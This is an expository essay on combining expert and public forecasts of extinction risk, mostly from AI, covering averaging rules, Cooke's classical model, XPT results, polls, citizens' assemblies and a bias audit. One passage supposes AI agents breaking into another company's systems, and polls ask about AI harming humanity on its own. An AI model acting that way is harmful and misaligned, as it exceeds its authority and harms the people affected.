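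The mean is correct if one of the judges is right and nobody can tell which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers one expert who says 1% and another who says 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

The mean also suits decisions about expected losses. Suppose a $10 million safety measure would prevent a $500 million accident, and two experts put the chance of the accident at 10% and 0.1%. The measure is worth buying under the mean, which implies an expected loss of about $25 million, but not under the geometric mean, which implies about $5 million. If the second expert then lowers their estimate to one in a billion, the mean hardly changes, but the expected loss under the geometric mean falls to about $5,000. It would be reckless to cancel the measure because one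 expert is extremely confident when the other still sees a 10% chance of the accident.

Even so, averaging too early can mislead. Suppose two experts put the risk of extinction at 1% and 0.01% a year. The mean is about 0.5% a year, and at that rate humanity would have a 0.6% chance of surviving for a thousand years. But if the first expert is right, the chance is almost zero, and if the second is right, it is 90%. Someone who trusts both equally should put the chance of survival at about 45%. The organiser should first work out the chance of survival under each expert's estimate, then average the results.

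The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all five judges learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, and the combined odds also rise tenfold, as they would for one person who held the combined estimate. The mean is not consistent, because updating the mean of 5.2% gives 36%, while averaging the five updated answers gives 23%. With an odd number of judges, the median is consistent, because the update doesn't change the order of their answers.

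The geometric mean also gives more weight to a well-informed person with an extreme view than the mean does. If an outsider says 10% and an insider says 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean is 1%. If the insider says 1 in 10,000, it falls to 0.33%. The mean is about 5% in both cases. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and some XPT participants did answer 0%. The organiser then has to replace the zeros with a small positive number. If ten of the 88 superforecasters had answered 0%, using one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million would lower the geometric mean about tenfold.

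No rule for combining judges' answers works unless we know how their information overlaps. Suppose a dealer gives Ann, Bob and Carol one card each from a set of three: a jack, a queen and a king. Ann and Bob look only at their own cards, and each says there is a 50% chance that Carol has the king. Any average of their answers is also 50%. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that neither Ann nor Bob has the king, so Carol must have it.

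### Evidence from ordinary forecasts

Ville Satopää and colleagues compared the rules in 2014, using forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the mean or the median. Raising the combined odds to a power greater than one improved the scores further. This adjustment, called extremising, pushes the result away from 50%. It makes sense if each forecaster hedges because they have only part of the evidence, since the group then has reason to be more confident than its members.

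A comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus ranked the three basic rules in the same order. The figures are average logarithmic penalties, so lower is better:

| Rule | More weight on recent forecasts | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.370 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.380 | 0.417 |
| Mean | 0.392 | 0.438 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule for combining them. Extremising with a power of 2.5 worsened the weighted geometric mean's score to 0.386. On a more recent set of 330 questions, the geometric mean's advantage over the median had nearly disappeared.

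These results may not apply to very small probabilities. The Metaculus comparison used whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so it can't show which rule is best when one person says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in a million. The rules can give enormously different results in that range, whereas for answers between 10% and 90% the mean and the geometric mean are usually within three percentage points of each other. Very small answers are also less trustworthy. The public's median extinction estimate fell roughly a millionfold when the answer format and examples changed. Each extra zero would have lowered the geometric mean, even if it came from the format rather than a change in belief.

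Extremising is riskier still. A power of 2.5 would turn the five judges' 0.66% into about 1 in 270,000. People who forecast extinction mostly know the same few arguments, so there is little reason to think they have enough separate evidence between them to justify such a large change.

For extinction, the median is probably the safest headline figure, since it doesn't depend on exactly how low the most sceptical judges' estimates are. Taking medians also improved accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions. The mean should appear beside the median for anyone calculating expected losses.

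### Cooke's classical model

All three rules give each judge the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, known as the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows, or will soon learn, but the experts don't. One study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. (The answer was 200.)

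For each seed question, the expert gives a median and two outer values. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lower value and a 5% chance that it is above the upper one. The three values create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the long run. The organiser counts how many true answers fall in each bin and calculates

discrepancy = 2 × sum of [observed × ln(observed ÷ expected)]

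Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and the true answers fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 across the bins:

| Where the truth fell | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower value | 0.5 | 2 | 5.545 |
| Between the lower value and the median | 4.5 | 3 | −2.433 |
| Between the median and the upper value | 4.5 | 3 | −2.433 |
| Above the upper value | 0.5 | 2 | 5.545 |

The discrepancy is 6.22. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is about 0.10 under the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's 90% ranges missed four of the ten answers instead of the expected one, but ten questions aren't enough to rule out bad luck.

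The score changes quickly as the counts change. With ten questions, the best possible score is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, while counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 would give about 0.002. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into small differences in score, partly because the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with only ten questions. In one of their examples, an expert who would have scored 0.83 gets only 0.39 because several of the expert's medians are exactly right, and the method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower bin.

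Someone could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score:

information = sum of [p × ln(p ÷ r)]

Here p is the probability in each bin (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) and r is the share of the whole plausible range that the bin covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, and one who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

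Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and experts below a chosen calibration score get no weight. If the first expert scores 0.10 for calibration and 1.1 for information, and the second scores 0.50 and 0.55, the products are 0.11 and 0.275, so they get 29% and 71% of the weight. The organiser then uses these weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions.

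### Do the weights help?

Many experts do badly on seed questions. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate.

Performance weights will look good on the questions used to calculate them, so a fairer test is to calculate them from some seed questions and check them on the others. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, reports that various researchers tried this after Delft University of Technology published its database of studies in 2008, and that their early results were uneven.

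Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts. They used 80% of the seed questions in each study to set the weights, scored the combined answers on the rest, and averaged the results over every such split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their combined score (calibration multiplied by information) was on average 1.63 times as high as that of equal weights.

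The gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges. Their calibration was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. That may be a good trade for estimating food poisoning, but it is less attractive for estimating extinction risk, where overconfidence is a major worry.

Critics including Kevin Wilson and Robert Winkler have questioned whether an expert's performance on seed questions reflects lasting skill, since some people might just have been tired that day or unlucky with the questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were only luck, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Cooke and colleagues think luck could still explain all the differences in about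 a fifth of the studies.

This is good evidence that some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty. The case for any particular set of weights is weaker. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, changing which questions set the weights often moved an expert from having no weight to having all of it. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their test supports the weighting method but not any specific result. Cooke invented the method, and the test's main measure is the same product that determines the weights.

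For best estimates, much of the benefit comes from simply averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result, rather than averaging their medians. Averaging the medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as this method and 1.65 times as large as performance weighting. Moving from equal weights to performance weights therefore reduced errors by only about another 12%.

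### Seed questions for extinction

The best seed questions are about the same subject as the real question and have answers that will be known soon after the elicitation. When that is impossible, organisers use related subjects or past results. One study was about a parasite's effects on an oyster species in which it had only just appeared, so there were no data. Its organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the species of interest.

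Human extinction has no closely comparable quantity with a known answer on which to test experts. An organiser could ask biosecurity experts how many laboratory infections a country recorded last year, or how long a vaccine took to reach a million people. Experts who answer such questions well may deserve more weight on similar quantities, but these concern only early steps towards extinction. Their answers wouldn't show who best understands whether isolated communities would survive.

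Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of judgement carries over to another. They cite studies in which people who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. The usual form of the model works only for quantities, such as numbers of infections. Cooke proposed a version for events that either happen or don't, but it needs many more seed questions, and organisers have rarely used it.

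The test also covers the wrong part of the distribution. The outer bins each hold 5% of the probability, so even fifty seed questions can't show whether someone distinguishes a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-100,000 one. Seed questions are therefore most useful for the measurable inputs to an estimate, while equal weights are easier to defend for the final probability of extinction.

### Eleven orders of magnitude

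The Forecasting Research Institute has published the individual XPT forecasts, which are much further apart than the group medians. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the risk below 1 in 5 million. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but two gave far lower ones.

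The group medians were also further apart for earlier dates:

| Extinction from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts ÷ superforecasters | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The experts' answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Publishing only the medians for 2100 therefore makes the participants seem to agree much more than they did.

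However, a count of orders of magnitude can exaggerate a disagreement. Someone who says one in a million and someone who says one in a trillion would support nearly the same policies, and perhaps neither has a clear reason for the extra zeros. People who say 1% and 30% are much closer on a logarithmic scale, but would probably want very different policies. A logarithmic chart shows the first disagreement well and a linear chart shows the second, so both are worth publishing.

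### What to publish

An organiser should publish every answer, a separate count of the zeros, and the results for each group. A single median for the XPT's AI forecasts would mostly reflect the superforecasters, who outnumbered the AI experts by 88 to 29.

A smooth combined curve can also hide disagreement. Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, argues that a combined distribution shouldn't suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and proposes a shape that gives each expert a visible peak. But in his example with six experts, the two who gave the same median merge into one peak. Plotting the individual answers beneath the curve solves this problem.

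The organiser should choose the combining rule before seeing any answers. Otherwise, someone could report the five judges' mean to raise the alarm, or their geometric mean to play down the risk. Cooke argues that people who commission a panel should agree in advance on how to collect and combine the judgements. Hanea, Nane and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Judgement in Risk and Decision Analysis*, list his conditions, which include opening all the data to review, even the experts' names. For existential risk, it seems better to keep the judges anonymous and publish each answer under a code, with the judge's field and reasons.

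It also helps to report how many judges are above the thresholds that matter for a decision, because those counts don't depend on any averaging rule. A report on the five judges might read:

The answers were 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Their median is 1% and their mean is 5.2%. We chose the median as our summary before collecting the answers. Four of the five judges put the risk above 0.05%, the level at which better screening of DNA orders would be worthwhile. One put it above 10%, the level at which a ban on the research would be worthwhile. The spread shows how much the judges disagree, but the true risk could lie outside it.

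### When no single number is defensible

Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, complain that risk assessments often reduce uncertainty to a single probability, which shows neither the plausible range nor the assumptions behind it. An alternative is an imprecise probability, which has a lower and an upper value. Someone with a range of 1% to 10% would bet on the event at odds that imply a probability of 1% or less, bet against it at odds that imply 10% or more, and not bet either way at odds in between.

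Bayes' rule applies to both ends of the range. If new evidence multiplies the odds by ten, a range of 0.1% to 10% becomes about 1% to 53%, and the ratio between the odds at the two ends stays the same. A range of 0% to 100% won't change with any ordinary evidence. A useful range therefore has to exclude some values from the start, and the organiser should ask the judges to explain why the risk couldn't reasonably be lower or higher. The distance between two groups' medians is a poor substitute for this range, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

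If a policy is worth adopting only above a level of risk that falls inside the range, say 3%, the government has to decide whether it would be worse to adopt the policy needlessly or to go without it when the risk was high enough to justify it.

Sometimes people don't know the possible outcomes or mechanisms well enough to give even a plausible range. Kutej and Rass call this ignorance. Dangers from technologies that nobody has invented yet may be an example. In these cases, an organiser can describe the scenarios the judges thought of and leave the probability blank.

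## Asking the public

In the pathogen example, better screening of DNA orders was worthwhile if the risk was above 0.05%, and a ban on the research was worthwhile if it was above 10%. Thresholds like these depend partly on how much risk people will accept, and expertise in pathogens doesn't entitle anyone to decide that for everyone else. An organiser can ask the public how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much risk of one is acceptable, and which outcomes they most want experts to investigate.

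Only the question about likelihood has an answer that events could prove wrong. If someone says that a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction is too much to accept in exchange for faster medical research, no later event can show they were mistaken, so an organiser who scores that answer for accuracy is treating a preference as a forecast. Others can still criticise the answer, for example because the person misunderstood the research.

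Many polls mix these questions. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that "concerned" could mean that people thought extinction was likely, thought it would be terrible, or were anxious about it. In its own poll that month, 72% of Americans said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

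*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* separates two of these meanings. Its 2024 questionnaire has one slider for the likelihood of extinction from AI and another for how much it would matter. The likelihood slider starts at 0%, which may pull answers towards zero, and moves in whole percentages, so it can't record a risk of 1 in 1,000.

### Three summaries of one survey

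In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the answers to match the US population, they estimated that the mean answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%. They also estimated that about 13% of people would say exactly zero.

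The summaries differ because a minority gave very high answers. These 100 invented answers produce almost the same figures:

| Answer | People | Percentage points added to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 | 0 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 8 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.8 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 15 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 16 | 8.0 |
| 70% | 16 | 11.2 |

The mean is 25.7%, and three quarters of it comes from the 32 people who answered 50% or 70%. If the 20 people who said 1% had said one in a million, the mean would have fallen by 0.2 percentage points and the median would have stayed at 15%. So we can't learn much from either figure about what the largest group believes. Elsey and Moss recommend showing the whole distribution and warn that people may not grasp what their percentages imply. When another survey gave examples of rare events and then asked for odds, the public's medians fell by a factor of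 more than half a million.

Polls that use verbal scales suggest less public concern. In the April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In a YouGov poll from about the same time that set no deadline, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. The deadline probably explains part of the difference. The labels may explain some of the rest, since "moderately likely" can mean 10% to one person and 40% to another.

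Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their views, by asking them to guess what percentage of other Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. Someone afraid of sounding unhinged might still report honestly what they think others believe. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Some people may have been holding back, or they may have overestimated how worried others were.

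### Questions that name no risk

A survey organiser can avoid prompting people to name AI by not mentioning it. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of these risks, has asked samples of 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The share who named AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in the first survey to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With samples of this size, the rise from 12% to 15% could be due to chance, but the rise from 15% to 24% is too large for that.

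The observatory's researcher calls this a rough method, because some participants didn't take the questions seriously. He still prefers it to asking for probabilities. When the group did that, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk.

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar question and compared the results with those of a 2023 YouGov poll that had offered a list of causes.

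| Cause of extinction | Named without a list | Chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The percentage for AI was almost twice as high among people given the list, even though they seem to have picked only about two causes on average, while nearly everyone who answered freely named three. Perhaps people don't think of AI until somebody mentions it, or they think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly.

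The hazards people name most often aren't necessarily the most likely. Nearly three times as many Britons named cosmic events as named AI, although Toby Ord puts the chance of an asteroid catastrophe at about one in a million. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) reported a similar mixture of plausible and implausible fears among Americans. An open question shows which dangers come to mind, but not whether someone who lists AI puts the risk at 50% or at one in a million.

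### Polls in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave Americans a list of possible causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. The share concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% in YouGov's November poll, and MarketingProfs reports 36% in late 2024. Concern rose again during 2025.

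Public attention grew sharply in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a post on X by Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 Americans that Public First ran for Politico that month. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later. The table compares these two polls with one of 3,008 voters taken before attention surged, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

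| Date in 2026 | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | Human extinction because of it is likely | 27% |
| 13–15 September | There is at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity | 63% |
| 30 September (published) | They are concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

These figures come from different questions, so they don't show that fear nearly tripled in four months. Someone who has always put the risk of extinction at 5% could say that it is unlikely, that there is a moderate risk of it, and that they are concerned. The news may have raised the September figures, but only repeating the June question would show by how much.

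Public First asked the same question in five other countries. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Talking Points Memo commented on the American results, saying that majority opinion is not a good proxy for reality on this question.

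### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of 70%, far higher than any of the public medians cited earlier. The event was a talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed his argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and then took questions. Soares and Kestin are also the study's two authors.

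About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study counts as 50% and 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change in the median looks larger because the median can only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

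Much of the result was present before the talk, when 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left early because they found the argument unconvincing, the matched sample overstates how persuasive it was.

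These 89 people gave higher answers, on average, at the end of the evening than at the start. The authors acknowledge that the design can't separate the effect of the arguments from the social pressure of sitting in that room. Nor can it show that anyone moved closer to the truth, because a persuasive sceptic might have lowered the same people's estimates. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which the authors take as a sign of real belief change. But a good speaker can make people more confident whether or not the argument is sound.

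Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. However, the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People surprised by the talk might then have decided that they hadn't known much before, which alone would produce some of this pattern. A better study would ask about prior knowledge when people arrive, hold a second evening with a sceptical speaker, assign people to the evenings at random, and survey everyone again months later.

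### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

A deliberative poll tries to find out what the public would think if people had time to learn about an issue. The organisers invite a random sample of the population and survey those who accept. They send them a briefing that sets out the main arguments on each side. The participants then discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, so the effect is

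(participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose support for a pause in AI development rises from 40% to 58% among participants in a deliberation. If it also rises from 41% to 53% among the controls because an AI accident was in the news that month, deliberation accounts for only 6 of the 18 points. The Harvard study had no comparison with a control group.

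A citizens' assembly also recruits at random and hears from experts, but it normally ends with joint recommendations instead of a second survey. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide and admits that they are slow and expensive. In June 2026, a report called for a permanent UK assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

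AI has been the subject of both. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups, to consider Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. In French-speaking Switzerland, organisers started with 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by age and sex. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 citizens produced 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and human control, and that a separate survey covered 734 residents. Neither project was about extinction, so they are evidence of little more than ordinary people's ability to work through AI policy.

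An assembly of 40 people is too small to measure national opinion. A result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, compared with about 7 points for 202 people. An assembly of that size is much better at bringing out minority views, because if 5% of the population holds a view, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 40 randomly chosen members holds it.

People can decline a random invitation, so the group that accepts may not be random. An assembly on human extinction would probably attract people who are worried or curious about the subject. Its organisers could ask everyone who accepts how worried they are about AI, and then choose members so that the spread of answers matches that in a national survey.

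### Briefings and facilitators

Whoever writes the briefing may decide the result. Ordinary polls suggest that descriptions can strongly affect people's answers. A Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Two months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found 48%. Rethink Priorities thought Monmouth's description might have made people imagine something hostile, although the two polls also offered different answer options.

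Mentioning counterarguments may affect people's answers less. Rethink Priorities told people that some technology leaders wanted a pause in AI research and that others disagreed, and 51% supported the pause. YouGov had found 58–61% support with three other wordings, but one of those also mentioned the opposition, and 60% of the people who saw it supported a pause.

A mediator can also change how much people agree. Tessler, Botvinick and Summerfield (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground*, describe an AI system that turned a group's opinions into a joint statement and revised it after hearing criticism. Participants endorsed its statements more strongly than those of a human mediator. Groups that used it became less divided, while sharing opinions alone had no such effect. Agreement at the end of a discussion is therefore not proof that the arguments were convincing.

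These are all short exercises, and a full weekend with a briefing book might work differently. An organiser could test for steering by having worried experts write one briefing and sceptics another, letting each side correct the other's factual errors, and assigning small groups to the two versions at random. The same can be done with facilitators. Because people in a group influence each other, the test needs more participants than an ordinary survey:

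effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers. If 200 people deliberate in groups of ten and the correlation is 0.1, their answers give as much information as those of about 105 people answering separately.

### How much risk, and of what

Pollsters rarely ask how much extinction risk people would accept. They ask about policy, and the answers depend heavily on the options offered. In Public First's poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated and 47% chose to slow down. Apparently, many people who prefer a pause to continuing as before would settle for a slowdown.

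Questions that state a trade-off come closer to measuring acceptable risk. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% chose safe development over staying ahead of other countries, and 23% chose the reverse. But these answers don't show whether people would tolerate a risk of 1% or only one in a million.

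Asking people directly for that threshold has the same problem as asking them for probabilities. If a person's probability estimate changes enormously when they give it as odds instead of a percentage, their threshold probably will too. It would be more useful to give an assembly the full range of expert estimates and ask what the government should do if the lowest is right and what it should do if the highest is right. Experts could then concentrate on the decisions where the two answers differ.

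*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded how clearly AI developers state the risk they are willing to accept. The evaluators wanted a maximum risk for each type of danger, stated as a probability and a severity. One company had no explicit limit and scored 8% on this part of its framework. If the public isn't asked how much risk is acceptable, others will decide, and until companies publish such limits, their staff are making that decision privately.

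The public can also say which outcomes deserve attention. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. A panel that estimates only the risk of losing control of AI would leave out deliberate misuse, which concerned more people.

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't treat it as a priority, though. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. When *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk mobilised them least, and those about jobs and children mobilised them most. Few people would say that losing a job is worse than extinction, but they may doubt that extinction will happen or see nothing they can do about it. An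 organiser needs to ask which is true before dropping the subject.

### Whether those at risk should judge it

A catastrophe would harm everyone alive, but a small number of people make the decisions that affect its likelihood. Few of us would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing just because its makers thought the risk was worth taking. Fortune (2023) published an argument for giving randomly chosen citizens a say over AI, perhaps through a global assembly, and cited the European Union's use of four panels of 200 citizens to discuss its future. Asking the public would also bring in people outside the narrow circles that produce most existential risk estimates.

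The usual reply is that public fear follows the news. One reader of *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* commented that polls on a subject people know nothing about never record real beliefs, and that the answers are easy to sway. Another reader answered that most people have no settled beliefs on most subjects, so they hold no truer opinion than the one they give in a poll.

The polling evidence for the reply is mixed. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, despite three more years of alarming headlines. The same news can affect people differently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42% to 61% among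 liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. In Britain, a poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* found that almost one in four people said they were using AI less or not at all because of the warnings. If they are telling the truth, their fear is strong enough to change what they do.

When AI agents break into another company's systems, everyone has a reason to raise their risk estimate somewhat. Following the news becomes a bias when people react to the amount of coverage and count ten articles about one accident as ten accidents.

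Treating a danger's likelihood and its acceptability as separate questions resolves much of this dispute. Being exposed to a danger doesn't help anyone judge how likely it is, and the public sample in the XPT was far less accurate than the other participants on short-run questions. But people who are exposed have a claim to say how much danger they will accept and which losses matter most to them. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* similarly argues that assemblies are well suited to judging values and acceptable risk, which doesn't require them to diagnose a technical problem. If experts provide the probabilities, a week of frightening headlines can distort the estimate less.

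When asked how much risk from AI they would accept, people may give a lower figure just after an accident than six months later, so an organiser should ask again before anyone treats their answer as settled. How much risk is acceptable also depends on AI's benefits, such as new medicines, so those need forecasting too. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone will find it hard to say what they would accept if the risk were only one in a million.

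## Testing the whole process for bias

By the time an estimate of extinction risk reaches a government, somebody has worded the question, picked the panel, run the discussion and chosen an average. A reviewer can't compare the result with what happened, but can find out how much it depends on those choices. An audit might have seven steps:

| Step | What the reviewer does | Bias it can detect |
|---|---|---|
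| 1. Coherence | Checks whether each judge's answers can all be true together | Careless answers, misread questions, effects of listing causes |
| 2. Randomised versions | Gives random halves of the panel different scales, orders, examples or labels | Format bias, anchoring |
| 3. Control questions | Asks about small risks of known size on the same form | Inflating small probabilities, or rounding them to zero |
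| 4. Composition | Drops or reweights groups, and compares people who quit with people who stayed | Selection bias |
| 5. Analysis | Changes the combining rule and the treatment of zeros | Choosing a convenient summary |
| 6. Repetition | Asks the same people again after a delay | Noise, overreaction to news |
| 7. Process review | Reads the contracts, the drafts and the plan | Influence from funders, organisers and editors |

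Steps 2, 3 and 6 need the organiser's cooperation before anyone answers the survey, so a reviewer who starts afterwards can usually do only the other four.

### Answers that can't all be true

For any judge, whatever the future holds,

P(AI extinction by 2030) ≤ P(AI extinction by 2050) ≤ P(AI extinction by 2100) ≤ P(extinction from any cause by 2100)

The estimate of total risk must also be at least as large as the estimate for any single cause. If the list of causes ends with "anything else", the total can't exceed the sum of the estimates for each cause. If respondents count each scenario only under its main cause, those estimates should add up to exactly the total.

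Suppose a judge fills in a form of this last kind as follows:

| Extinction from... | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI, by 2030 | 0.5% |
| AI, by 2050 | 4% |
| AI, by 2100 | 3% |
| Nuclear war, by 2100 | 0.5% |
| Pathogens, by 2100 | 2% |
| Anything else, by 2100 | 0.5% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 2% |

The estimated chance of extinction from AI is lower by 2100 than by 2050, which is impossible because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2050. The estimate for AI by 2100 is also higher than the estimate for all causes, and the estimates for the four causes add up to 6%, three times the estimate for all causes.

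It's better to ask the judge to resolve these conflicts than to have a reviewer repair the answers, because different repairs give different results. Raising the total to 6% leaves AI at 3% by 2100, while cutting every cause to a third, to match the total of 2%, reduces AI to 1%. Either way, the 2050 figure still has to change. The organiser should send the form back, show the judge the conflicting answers side by side without suggesting a correction, and ask which ones they would change and why. The organiser should also keep the original answers and publish the panel's median before and after the corrections. If the judge doesn't reply, the organiser can report the median with and without their form.

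Checking the medians alone isn't enough, because they can be in the right order even when some judges' answers aren't. The XPT superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI rise from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.38% by 2100, as they should. Their 2030 figure is also below the 0.01% they gave for an AI catastrophe by that date, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The medians will be in order if every judge's answers are, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose three judges answer 1%, 2% and 3% for extinction by 2030, and 5%, 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100. The medians rise from 2% to 5%, although the second judge has contradicted themselves by giving a lower probability for the later date.

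Some estimates that seem contradictory are consistent. Under the XPT's definitions, extinction doesn't imply a global catastrophe, because humanity could dwindle to extinction over centuries without ever losing a tenth of its population within five years. A judge who gives extinction a higher probability than global catastrophe may have noticed this, but more likely they misread something.

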